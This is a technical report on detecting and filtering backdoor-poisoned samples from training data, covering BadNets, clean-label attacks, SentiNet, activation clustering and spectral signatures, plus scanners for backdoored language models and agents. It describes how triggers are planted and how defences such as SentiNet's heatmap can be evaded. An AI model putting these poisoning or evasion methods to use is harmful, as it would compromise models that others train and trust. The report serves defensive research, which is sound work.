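# Filtering Backdoor Samples from Training Data by a Model's Own Internal Signals: From SentiNet to Attention Profiling

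## Backdoor poisoning and the task of filtering it

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally unless its input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance, called the target output. An attacker with access to the model's weights can edit them directly, but most published attacks instead alter some of the training examples. These altered examples are called poisoned samples, and the model learns the backdoor from them during ordinary training.

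Training sets come from web pages, contractors and customers, and few developers can check every item. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired domains that it indexed (cited in Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE*). Since 2018, researchers have tried to find poisoned samples automatically by observing how a model responds to each example in its training set.

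### How an attacker plants a backdoor through data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example. The researchers used an image classifier, a network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, and 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training set. The network trained on this set classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network with no backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

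The model learns the backdoor through ordinary training, which reinforces any feature that predicts the label. In the poisoned set, the yellow square predicts "speed limit" very well. Accuracy on held-out clean pictures, the usual quality check, doesn't reveal the backdoor because none of those pictures contains the square.

Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest trainer, a firm to which the user outsources the work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who does not know the model, cannot see the other training data and can only add a few samples. Adding about 50 samples to some 600,000 face pictures produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Work on filtering mostly assumes this kind of attacker, who contributes data but takes no part in the training. The defender holds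 the whole dataset and runs the training but, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *SCR*, does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target.

Two quantities describe an attack. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set, so in the face experiment it was below 0.01%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the target output. The usual definition leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway:

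attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | true label of x ≠ target ]

Here f is the model and T(x) is the input x with the trigger added.

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the label doesn't match the picture. This mismatch can help reveal the poisoned pictures. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to compute the loss of every picture in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. (The loss is higher when the classifier gives the picture's label a lower probability.) The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

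A clean-label attack removes this trace by leaving every label correct. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the target class, only one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. The model can recognise a correctly labelled bird from the bird itself, so it can ignore the trigger. They therefore made the pictures harder for the model to recognise before adding the trigger, either by blending them towards another class with an image generator or by adding small adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes computed to mislead a separately trained classifier. A person still sees a bird, but the model finds the trigger easier to learn. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that clean-label poisoning typically takes more samples but is more realistic, because attackers often do not control the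 labels. For instance, someone who submits a malicious file to a threat-intelligence platform leaves the labelling to antivirus software.

Human inspection helps little. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators examined samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the image but not the label. The trigger also need not be a patch. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also covers faint patterns blended over the whole image, natural attributes such as glasses, and slight geometric warps.

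### Filtering data, checking inputs, inspecting models

The term "backdoor detection" refers to three different tasks. The rest of this report covers training-set filtering, in which a defender who holds the data decides whether to delete each sample before training the final model.

A defender at run time has a deployed model and must accept or reject each input as it arrives. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed *STRIP* for this setting. Their defender has a small set of clean samples but never sees the poisoned training data, since an attacker who supplies a model is unlikely to include data that would expose the attack.

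The remaining task is to decide whether a given model has a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, focused its TrojAI programme on this, and teams wrote detectors to predict whether a trained model had a backdoor. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme chose this task because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data. The programme's initial scope did not include finding poisoned samples in a dataset.

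A detection rate of 99% therefore means little unless we know whether it counts training samples, live inputs or whole models. The consequences of a false alarm also differ. Someone filtering training data loses one example, and someone defending a model at run time refuses one legitimate request, but a buyer who believes a false alarm about a model may discard the whole model.

Still, a signal invented for one job often serves another, because all three jobs depend on the fact that a backdoored model processes triggered inputs differently. A run-time check measures that difference on an incoming input. A defender can use the same check as a filter by training a model on a suspect dataset and then running the check on that dataset. Filtering also lets the defender compare thousands of suspect samples with one another, whereas a run-time defender judges one input at a time. However, the defender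 may lack the clean set used to tune the run-time check.

Some of the signals used to filter training data also help to inspect finished models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for finished language models that relies on two effects of a trigger, both of which data filters also use. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the entropy of its output (how widely it spreads probability over possible continuations) collapses because only the attacker's response remains likely. The scanner has no triggered text to start from, so it first induces the model to repeat memorised training data, in which poisoned examples turn up more often than clean ones, and then scores fragments of that text as possible triggers. A data filter can skip the extraction because the triggers are already in the dataset.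 The scanner's main weakness is with open-ended responses. Microsoft found that it works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and a filter that looks for collapsed entropy may struggle with open-ended responses for the same reason.

### What the defender can read and what the defender knows

In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. Traces like this are what an internal signal is meant to pick up. The main ones are these:

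- A saliency map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the output, and a patch trigger may stand out on it.
- Activations are the numbers that the network's inner units produce for a sample, and poisoned samples may form a cluster of their own among them.
- Output probabilities under perturbation show whether a prediction survives when the defender blends or otherwise disturbs the input, as a prediction that rests on a strong trigger often does.
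- The loss measures how badly the model fits a sample's label, and poisoned samples can be unusually hard or unusually easy to fit.
- Gradients measure how the loss would change with small changes to the weights or activations, and samples that teach the same backdoor may pull in a common direction.
- Attention weights, in the transformer networks behind current language models, give the share of influence that each part of the input has on the next piece of output, and a trigger can take an outsized share.

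A filter must both read a signal and determine what value counts as suspicious. Methods differ greatly in what they assume when setting that value.

The best-equipped defender has clean reference data, samples known to be free of poison. Han and colleagues list defences that assume 100 such samples, others that assume 1,000, and one that by default uses a fifth of the training data, which is 10,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. Getting enough samples is easier than ensuring they are all clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that effective defences can work with a clean subset of less than 1% of the dataset, but are sensitive to its purity. In tests that Han and colleagues summarise, five representative defences collapsed when less than 1% of their "clean" set was poisoned, and for one of them a single poisoned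 picture among 100 pushed results below the random baseline. People miss most clean-label poisons, so this purity is hard to guarantee by manual inspection.

The next defender has no clean samples but knows the poisoning rate or the target class. Either fact makes the decision much easier. A defender who knows the rate can delete that fraction of the samples, starting with the highest-scoring, and one who knows the class can search only there. Defenders outside a laboratory are unlikely to have this information, so scores obtained with it overstate how well a method would work in practice. When Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors, they supplied one of them, SPECTRE, with both the target class and the number of poisons, and labelled the arrangement "semi-oracle".

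The defender at the bottom has neither, and this defender's task is called unsupervised filtering. It still requires assuming something about the attack. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without such an assumption, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Statistically, a yellow square that goes with "speed limit" is the same sort of thing as a red octagon that goes with "stop". So every unsupervised filter relies on an assumption about poison instead of clean data, for example that poisoned samples are a minority and resemble each other, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

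A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data is also in this weakest position. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a general model further on them. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the provider has limited or no control over the uploaded data. The customer may be the attacker, or may have gathered the examples from a crowd that included one. A clean reference set would need normal examples of the customer's task, and often the only source of those is the suspect upload itself. If the answers are free text, the provider also has no list of classes from which to collect a few references each. But the provider does control the training run and can read every value inside the model. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) describes a filter designed for this setting, which uses attention as its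 signal and needs no clean data.

### The filtering loop and how to score it

Most filters of this kind follow the same procedure. The defender first trains a model on all the suspect data, including the poison, because a model's internal signals can reveal the trigger only if the model has learned it. The defender then scores every training sample, picks a threshold, deletes the samples on the wrong side of it, and retrains on the rest.

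A defender with clean reference samples can set the threshold from how high those samples score. Without them, the defender has to set it from the distribution of the scores, often using a Gaussian mixture model. This model fits the scores as a sum of bell curves, and the defender treats one of the curves as suspicious. A rule that always finds two groups will also delete samples from an unpoisoned dataset, so a filter needs to be tested on clean data. Yang and colleagues ran their filter, which uses 30 clean references per class, on three unpoisoned datasets, and it removed nothing.

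Four numbers describe the deletions:

- recall, or true positive rate = poisons removed / all poisons
- false positive rate = clean samples removed / all clean samples
- precision = poisons removed / all samples removed
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Papers on run-time detection use different terms for the first two measures. Gao and colleagues call the false positive rate the false rejection rate, and their false acceptance rate is one minus recall.

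Recall and false positive rate are the pair that papers usually report, and together they can give too rosy a picture. Take 50,000 samples with a poisoning rate of 1%, which makes 500 poisons and 49,500 clean samples. A filter with 99% recall and a 2% false positive rate sounds excellent. It removes 495 poisons and 990 clean samples, so its precision is 495/1,485, or 33%, and its F1 is 0.50. Two of every three deleted samples were harmless. With poisoning rate ρ, recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is

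precision = ρr / (ρr + (1 − ρ)f)

The same filter would reach 85% precision if 10% of the data were poisoned, but less than 5% if only 0.1% were. To reach 90% precision at the original poisoning rate of 1%, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%.

Yang and colleagues tested detectors on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack at 1% poisoning. PSBD, which measures how predictions shift when random units of the network are switched off, caught every poisoned picture at a false positive rate of 11.31%. That means deleting 500 poisoned pictures and about 5,600 clean ones, a precision of 8%. Yang and colleagues' own method caught 98.2% of the poisoned pictures at a false positive rate of 1.02%, but about half of the pictures it deleted were clean.

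How much this matters depends on which samples the filter deletes and how the provider uses the flags. Losing 990 pictures at random from 49,500 should do little harm, but if all of them come from one class of 5,000, that class shrinks by about a fifth. A precision of 33% is also a poor basis for accusing a customer over the flagged samples.

Even a few missed poisons may be enough to keep a backdoor working. The filter in the example leaves five among 48,515 samples, a rate of 0.01%. Chen and colleagues planted a working backdoor in a face recogniser at a slightly lower rate, though with ten times as many poisons. No general recall figure is safe, and the only real check is to retrain the model and measure the attack success rate again. Yang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10. After their filter, the average attack success rate was 0.54%. It was 93.56% when they instead deleted the same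 number of pictures from each class at random, so the smaller dataset does not explain the filter's effect. Overall accuracy after filtering was 94.61%, against 94.97% for a model trained on data that had never been poisoned.

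## SentiNet (2018): testing whether one image region overrides others

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually wants one trigger that works on any image. The yellow square in the stop-sign attack, for example, has to override everything else in the picture, including the red octagon and the word "stop". *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) bases its detector on this requirement. If a patch overrides everything around it, cutting it out and pasting it onto unrelated images should change the model's predictions for those images too. Small ordinary image regions, such as a dog's ear pasted onto a picture of a bus, rarely have this effect.

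SentiNet targets what Chou and colleagues call localized universal attacks. "Localized" means that the malicious pattern fits in a small contiguous part of the image, and "universal" means that the attacker makes it once and reuses it on many images. An attacker can mount such an attack by poisoning the training data, by editing a finished network's weights (trojaning), or by computing an adversarial patch, a sticker whose pattern exploits weaknesses already present in a normally trained model. SentiNet tests only the pattern's effect on predictions, so it can be used without knowing which method the attacker chose. A more reliable trigger should also be easier to detect.

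### Finding the region behind a prediction

SentiNet examines one input at a time. Suppose a face-recognition network receives a photo of a woman with a small square pattern in the corner and identifies her as "A.J. Buckley". SentiNet first has to find which parts of the photo produced that answer.

It does this with a heatmap method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are small grids that each record where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ from a late layer and measures how the score yᶜ for a class c would change with each of them. (The score is the network's raw output for the class, before conversion to a probability.) Averaging this gradient over all Z positions in the grid gives each map a weight:

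αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ ), where ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

A high value marks where the network found patterns that raise the score for class c. Values below zero likely belong to other classes, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps with negative values located objects less well. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for the last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used image network. SentiNet keeps the cells above 15% of the maximum intensity, the same cut-off that Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects. These cells form a mask that outlines the region behind the prediction.

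In the face-recognition example, the mask covers the trigger but also much of the woman's face. SentiNet therefore tries to identify what else is in the photo and remove it from the mask. The selective search algorithm uses patterns and edges to divide the photo into many overlapping segments, and the network classifies each one separately. Because the trigger is small, some segments will miss it, and the network can still recognise the woman from those. SentiNet keeps the k most confident classes other than the one predicted for the whole photo. Chou and colleagues recommend setting k slightly above the number of classes in a typical image, so they used k = 2 for ImageNet, whose pictures contain about 1.5 classes each. SentiNet then computes a Grad-CAM mask for each of these classes and subtracts it from the original mask, ideally leaving only the trigger. It also keeps the original mask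 as a candidate in case the subtraction removes too much.

### Pasting the region onto clean images

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean test images, 100 in most of the experiments. It then counts the images fooled, meaning those the network now assigns to the class it predicted for the suspect input.

The count of fooled images alone would make large harmless objects look suspicious. A dog's head that fills half the frame hides most of the test image, so the network will often, and reasonably, classify the result as "dog". SentiNet controls for this by filling the same region with an inert pattern, such as random noise, and pasting that onto the test images. It then averages the network's confidence in its predictions. High confidence suggests that enough of each image remains visible for the network to recognise it, so occlusion can't explain the fooled images, while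 low confidence suggests that occlusion can explain them.

In a hypothetical example, one region fools the model on 95 of 100 images, and noise of the same shape leaves the average confidence at 0.9. The region has overridden objects that were still visible. Another region fools the model on 60 images, but noise of its shape cuts the average confidence to 0.3, so that region probably worked just by covering the objects.

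Each input thus becomes a point with two coordinates, and both tend to be high for triggered inputs. Training a classifier to separate clean from triggered points would require examples of the attack, which a defender is unlikely to have, so Chou and colleagues used only clean points. They divided one axis into intervals, took the highest clean points in each and fitted a curve to them by least squares. SentiNet flags an input if its point lies beyond the curve by more than a set distance, which they estimated from the clean points outside the curve.

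### Results on three kinds of attack

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks that other researchers had released. The detection rates below include only triggered inputs that fooled the network.

| Task | Attack | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Trojaned weights, noise as inert pattern | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Face recognition | Trojaned weights, checkerboard as inert pattern | 99.2% | 0.5% |
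| Traffic signs | Backdoor from poisoned data | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet objects | One adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet objects | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet objects | Printed patch, filmed | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The paper reports an average true positive rate of 96.22% and an average true negative rate (the share of clean inputs that pass) of 95.36%. These are unweighted means of the five digital experiments, of which two test the trojaned network, two test adversarial patches, and one tests the poisoned network. Weighting the three attack types equally lowers both averages to about 94%.

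The traffic-sign result is the worst of the six, and it matters most for filtering training data because only that backdoor came from poisoned data. The network, which Gu and colleagues had trained for their work on BadNets, misread stop signs with a yellow flower on them as warning signs in 134 of 145 pictures. SentiNet caught 114 of those and wrongly flagged 19 of the 145 clean pictures. Chou and colleagues think the likely cause is a coarser heatmap. The layer that Grad-CAM uses in this network has a 12 × 12 grid, compared with 16 × 16 in the face network, so the masks include parts of the image unrelated to the trigger. That is plausible, but with only one poisoned network, it is hard to separate the effect of the grid from that of the backdoor.

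On a training set with 1% poison, a filter with these error rates would remove mostly clean samples. Its precision would be about 6% using the traffic-sign figures and 17% using the headline averages.

The filmed experiment showed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The unprotected network correctly classified all 610 frames without the patch and misclassified all 541 with it. SentiNet made mistakes on both sets, but a majority vote over every ten frames corrected all of them. A defender with a live camera can use such a vote, but a dataset of single photographs has only one image of each scene.

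### Attackers who know the defence

Chou and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows exactly how SentiNet works. They examined attacks on each component, but did most of their experiments on the heatmap. An attacker who can alter every pixel can make Grad-CAM produce almost any heatmap, but such an attack is no longer localized. With changes confined to the patch, they could not move the heatmap elsewhere. They could shrink it, but the patch then fooled the network less often. The best compromise they found both fooled the network and escaped the heatmap about 10% of the time.

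SentiNet defends the security of its class proposals by argument. After an inspection of selective search, it concludes that an attacker who controls a small part of an image probably can't dictate how the algorithm segments the rest. It judges another possible attack on this step very difficult and invites other researchers to try it. A dishonest trainer could also try to undermine the final decision by teaching the network to respond to the inert pattern. The defender can counter this by choosing the pattern after training, and the face-recognition results suggest that the choice makes little difference to accuracy.

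Patches that covered more than about 35% of the image could evade SentiNet by falling below its boundary and still succeed 90% of the time. At that size, it is unclear what counts as an attack, since a large enough photo of a real toaster will also make the network classify the image as a toaster.

Later tests by other researchers found the heatmap less reliable. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested SentiNet on four models with backdoors in their visual prompts, which are learned pixel patterns that adapt a fixed model to a new task. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images per model, SentiNet missed no triggered images on a ResNet-50 but missed 35.2% on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In every miss, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately. SentiNet also rejected between 8.5% and 11.3% of clean images, depending on the model.

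When the same study deliberately weakened the ResNet-50 backdoor so that it worked on about 62% of images, SentiNet's miss rate rose from zero to 37.1%. This fits Chou and colleagues' finding that concealing a backdoor lowers its success rate. An attacker may accept that tradeoff, since a backdoor that works on about six in ten images is still a serious problem for whoever deploys the model.

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) tested a classifier that used SentiNet's scores. The classifier was at least 97% accurate on ordinary backdoors. When the attacker controlled training and disguised the explanations, its accuracy was at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

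### Why SentiNet is not an unsupervised filter

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, class SentiNet among the defences that inspect inputs at test time. They note that it requires access to the network's internals and a supply of benign images, and that it assumes a small local trigger with recognisable edges. They add that it implicitly assumes the trigger works on images of any class. A trigger that works only on stop signs would do little when pasted onto pictures of other things. A pattern blended faintly over the whole image has no region to cut out, and Grad-CAM failed to find the trigger regions in the attack from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), which gives every image its own trigger.

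SentiNet is hard to use on a suspect dataset mainly because it needs clean images, both as backgrounds for pasting and as the examples that define the boundary. If a defender drew both sets from the suspect data, which is mostly clean, the pasting step could probably tolerate it, since one bad background in a hundred barely changes the count. The boundary is more fragile because it depends on the most extreme points in the sample. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random hundred images have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. That image's point would probably lie where triggered inputs gather, and it could pull the boundary outwards far enough for other triggered inputs to pass as clean.

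Clean-label poisons raise a further difficulty for SentiNet. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, the trigger always pointed to a different class from the rest of the image, so SentiNet could separate the two by subtraction. But in a clean-label picture of a bird, the bird and the trigger both support the same prediction. SentiNet leaves the predicted class out of its proposals, so it has no mask for removing the bird. It would have to test a large region containing both, and the fooled images might then look like an effect of occlusion under the inert control.

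Running time is a smaller concern. SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image on the hardware of the time, three quarters of it in selective search. Chou and colleagues rejected neural segmentation, which is much faster, because an attacker can manipulate its output. They considered SentiNet too slow for autonomous driving, but a training set of 50,000 images would take about 35 hours on one processor, and a defender could split the work across several.

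### What later methods kept

Some later defences kept the heatmap but handled the suspicious region differently. Februus, which Guo and colleagues describe as inspired by SentiNet, cuts out the region and repaints it with an image generator so that the system can still classify the input. Other defences dropped the search for a region. STRIP blends whole images together and measures how stable the prediction is, while Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output.

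SentiNet tests image regions by transplanting them, while two detectors from 2026 remove them. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes one that needs no access to the model's internals. It masks the cells of a grid one by one to find sensitive areas, then removes candidate segments and measures how much CLIP's representation of the image changes. If the change is large, the detector flags the removed segment as a likely trigger.

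The other protects agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots and clicking. On a normal step the user's instruction determines the action, but on a triggered step a screen region that the instruction never mentions may determine it instead. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by substituting other instructions and blurring parts of the screen, each time measuring how far the agent's internal state moves. Unusual but harmless screens also produce large movements, so the method compares each result with clean steps that are equally unusual. SentiNet's inert pattern serves much the same purpose. Against five types of attack, the method caught between 89.8% and 100% of triggered steps with a target false positive rate of 1%. It is still a run-time check and still needs clean data, about 400 steps for calibration. With only 200, detection of a trigger blended over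 the whole screen fell to 71.5%.

The paper behind BYE, a 2025 filter for vision-language models, describes SentiNet in a way that needs correcting. Rong and colleagues summarise it as a saliency score taken from an intermediate feature map F:

S(i, j) = max over c of F(c, i, j)

Here c numbers the channels of the feature map, not the classes. The formula takes the strongest activation at each position, regardless of how much it contributes to the prediction, so a vivid but irrelevant object could score as highly as a trigger. Grad-CAM instead weights each channel by its effect on a particular class and then adds the channels up. SentiNet uses the Grad-CAM map only to propose regions. It then judges those regions by pasting them onto other images, a step the formula omits.

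Rong and colleagues argue that SentiNet does not carry over to transformer models because it relies on convolutional architectures and localized activation patterns. This is a fair objection to the heatmap, which is computed from convolutional feature maps, but the pasting test uses only the model's predictions and could run on any image classifier. BYE kept SentiNet's search for a concentrated signal but dropped the pasting test, so it does not need clean images. It still relies on triggers being local, and Liu and colleagues report that it is ineffective against triggers spread across the whole image.

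## Activation clustering and spectral signatures (2018): filtering with no clean data

Unlike SentiNet, two methods published in November 2018 need no clean images. Earlier defences for handwritten digits had assumed between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted images. Both new methods train a network on the suspect data and search its activations, class by class, for samples that differ from the rest. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) sorts each class into two clusters. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) ranks the samples of each class along a single direction and deletes the most extreme.

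### Splitting each class in two

A backdoored network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square, the trigger, as speed-limit signs. It recognises the real sign by its speed-limit features. Chen and colleagues argue that in the altered sign it detects stop-sign features together with the trigger. The two signs should therefore produce different activations.

To find it, the defender runs every training sample through the trained network and records the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. The defender then groups the recorded vectors by label and analyses each group separately. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so Chen and colleagues first reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other. (Six or fourteen numbers worked about as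 well.) Finally, they split each group into two clusters using k-means with k = 2. The algorithm places two centres and adjusts them to reduce the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The points nearest each centre form a cluster.

They tried this on three datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they inverted a few corner pixels on some images of each digit and labelled those images as the next digit. For traffic signs, they repeated the stop-sign attack from BadNets. For text, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled the reviews negative. With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with an F1 of 99.96%, and the F1 was 100% on the signs and the reviews. Clustering the raw MNIST pixels gave an F1 of only 15.8%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned.

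Chen and colleagues tested whether activation clustering still works when a class contains several kinds of image, which might form separate clusters. They merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and activation clustering still detected the poison with an F1 of 99.68%. Their explanation is that the network has to learn to distinguish a 4 from a 7, but doesn't need to distinguish a 7 from an 8 once they share a label. This relies on the poison coming from another class, so it gives no reason to expect clean-label poison, which comes from the target class itself, to form a separate cluster.

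After finding the poisoned samples, the defender can give them back their original labels instead of deleting them, then continue training to repair the model quickly. On MNIST, this took 14 passes over the relabelled samples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

### The forced split

K-means with k = 2 returns two clusters even for a class with no poison in it, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

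- Exclusionary reclassification: retrain the network without the suspect cluster, then have it classify that cluster. Real speed-limit signs should mostly come back as speed limits, but stop signs with a square should come back as stop signs, because the new network never learned the trigger. The score is the number of samples that get their given label, divided by the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison.
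- Relative size: poison should form a cluster about as large as the poisoned share of the class, while a clean class should split more or less evenly.
- Silhouette score: this measures how much closer the points are to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that two clusters describe the class well.

They ran all three on ten classes, each with and without poison.

| Test | With poison | Without poison |
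|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of samples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Reclassification separates the two columns by a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. But it requires another training run and depends on the poisoned samples being mislabelled. A correctly labelled bird image with a trigger would probably still be classified as a bird and pass the test.

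The tests that need less computation show little or no difference between clean and poisoned classes. The class of clean 4s split 30/70, and the poisoned warning-sign class split 29/71. The warning-sign class had a silhouette score of 0.09 with or without poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) later found that silhouette scores overlapped heavily between sets of images with and without triggers, and many of the trigger-free sets scored among the highest. Those triggers came from weaknesses in normally trained models, so the result tests the score on a different kind of backdoor.

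The forced split can lead a defender who skips the tests to discard clean data. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (*art.defences.detector.poison*), the open-source library in which Chen and colleagues released their method, offers a "smaller" rule that marks the cluster with fewer samples as poison. Going by the splits in the table, filtering an unpoisoned dataset with this rule would remove 30% to 47% of every class.

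Small amounts of poison cause a different problem, because k-means may not isolate them. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, retested activation clustering with the size test while varying the poisoned share of the target class. The method did well when that share was 20% to 30%. With a small square trigger on MNIST, it caught 9.9% of the poisoned samples when they made up 5% of the class, and none when they made up 2.5%.

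A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the clean activations form a bell-shaped cloud with variance σ² along their widest direction, and a fraction p of the class is poison at distance d from the clean centre, off to one side. Putting the poison in its own cluster lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres by p(1 − p)d², while cutting the whole class in half across its widest direction lowers it by about 0.64σ². K-means favours the split with the larger reduction. At p = 25%, it isolates the poison once d exceeds about 1.8σ, but at p = 2.5% the poison has to be more than 5σ away.

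### Scoring samples along one direction

Spectral signatures replace the clusters with a ranking. Write rᵢ for the activation vector of sample i and r̄ for the average over its class. Tran and colleagues subtract r̄ from every vector, stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and compute the matrix's top right singular vector v. This is the direction along which the class varies most. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average in that direction:

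τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The defender supplies an upper bound m on the number of poisoned samples. Because the target class is unknown, the filter deletes the 1.5m highest-scoring samples from each class. The defender then retrains the model from scratch.

To see why poison should score highly, treat the class as a mixture of clean samples, with mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, and a fraction ε of poisoned ones, with mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. If Δ = μ_D − μ_W is the gap between the means, the covariance of the whole class is

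Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The ΔΔᵀ term comes only from the difference between the two groups' centres, so all of its variance lies along the line joining them. If the gap is wide enough, this extra variance exceeds the natural variance in every other direction, and v turns towards that line. The overall average stays close to the clean samples because they are the majority, so the poisoned samples lie far from it along v.

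Tran and colleagues prove that this works when ε is below 1/2, neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

There is then a cut-off distance along v such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie within it. The proof shows that v captures at least two thirds of the squared gap, then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the fraction of any distribution that can lie far from its mean. The condition is demanding at low poisoning rates. At ε = 5%, the two means must be about 11σ apart. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants.

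The spectral signatures experiments used CIFAR-10, with single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. Each added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a target class of 5,000. In one case, adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613 but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207, as the argument predicts. The method found nothing when applied to raw pixels.

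With 500 poisoned images, the filter never left more than seven in the data. The highest attack success rate after retraining was 8.2%, but a network trained only on clean data put 8.0% of the same triggered images in that target class. With 250 poisoned images, the filter left 57 in the worst case, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for the clean network. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

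That accuracy held even though the filter deleted many clean images. A defender who correctly expects 250 poisons deletes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in all, so at most 7% of the deleted images are poisoned. The filter deletes just as many images from a clean dataset and, unlike Chen and colleagues' method, has no tests for identifying clean classes.

### A small example

Suppose the network has only two activations, so each image is a point on a plane. A class has eight clean images, two at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned images at (5, 0).

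The average is (1, 0). After subtracting it, the squared horizontal coordinates add up to 44 and the squared vertical ones to 4, so v is horizontal. Each poisoned image scores 16, and the clean ones score 0, 1 or 4. A defender who expects two poisoned images deletes three images, including both poisoned ones and a clean one with a score of 4. The guarantee applies here because the squared gap is 25, and it only has to be at least 15 when the clean variance is 0.5 in each direction and ε is 0.2.

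K-means also isolates the two poisoned images. If the defender removes them and runs k-means again, it splits the eight clean images into two groups of four.

The filter and k-means both fail if the clean class is stretched vertically by moving the points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) to (0, 6) and (0, −6). The poison stays where it was, but the squared vertical coordinates now add up to 144, so v is vertical. The poisoned images score 0, and the filter deletes three of the four clean images at the ends. For k-means, the total squared distance is 148 if it isolates the poison and only 95.5 if it isolates the two images at the top.

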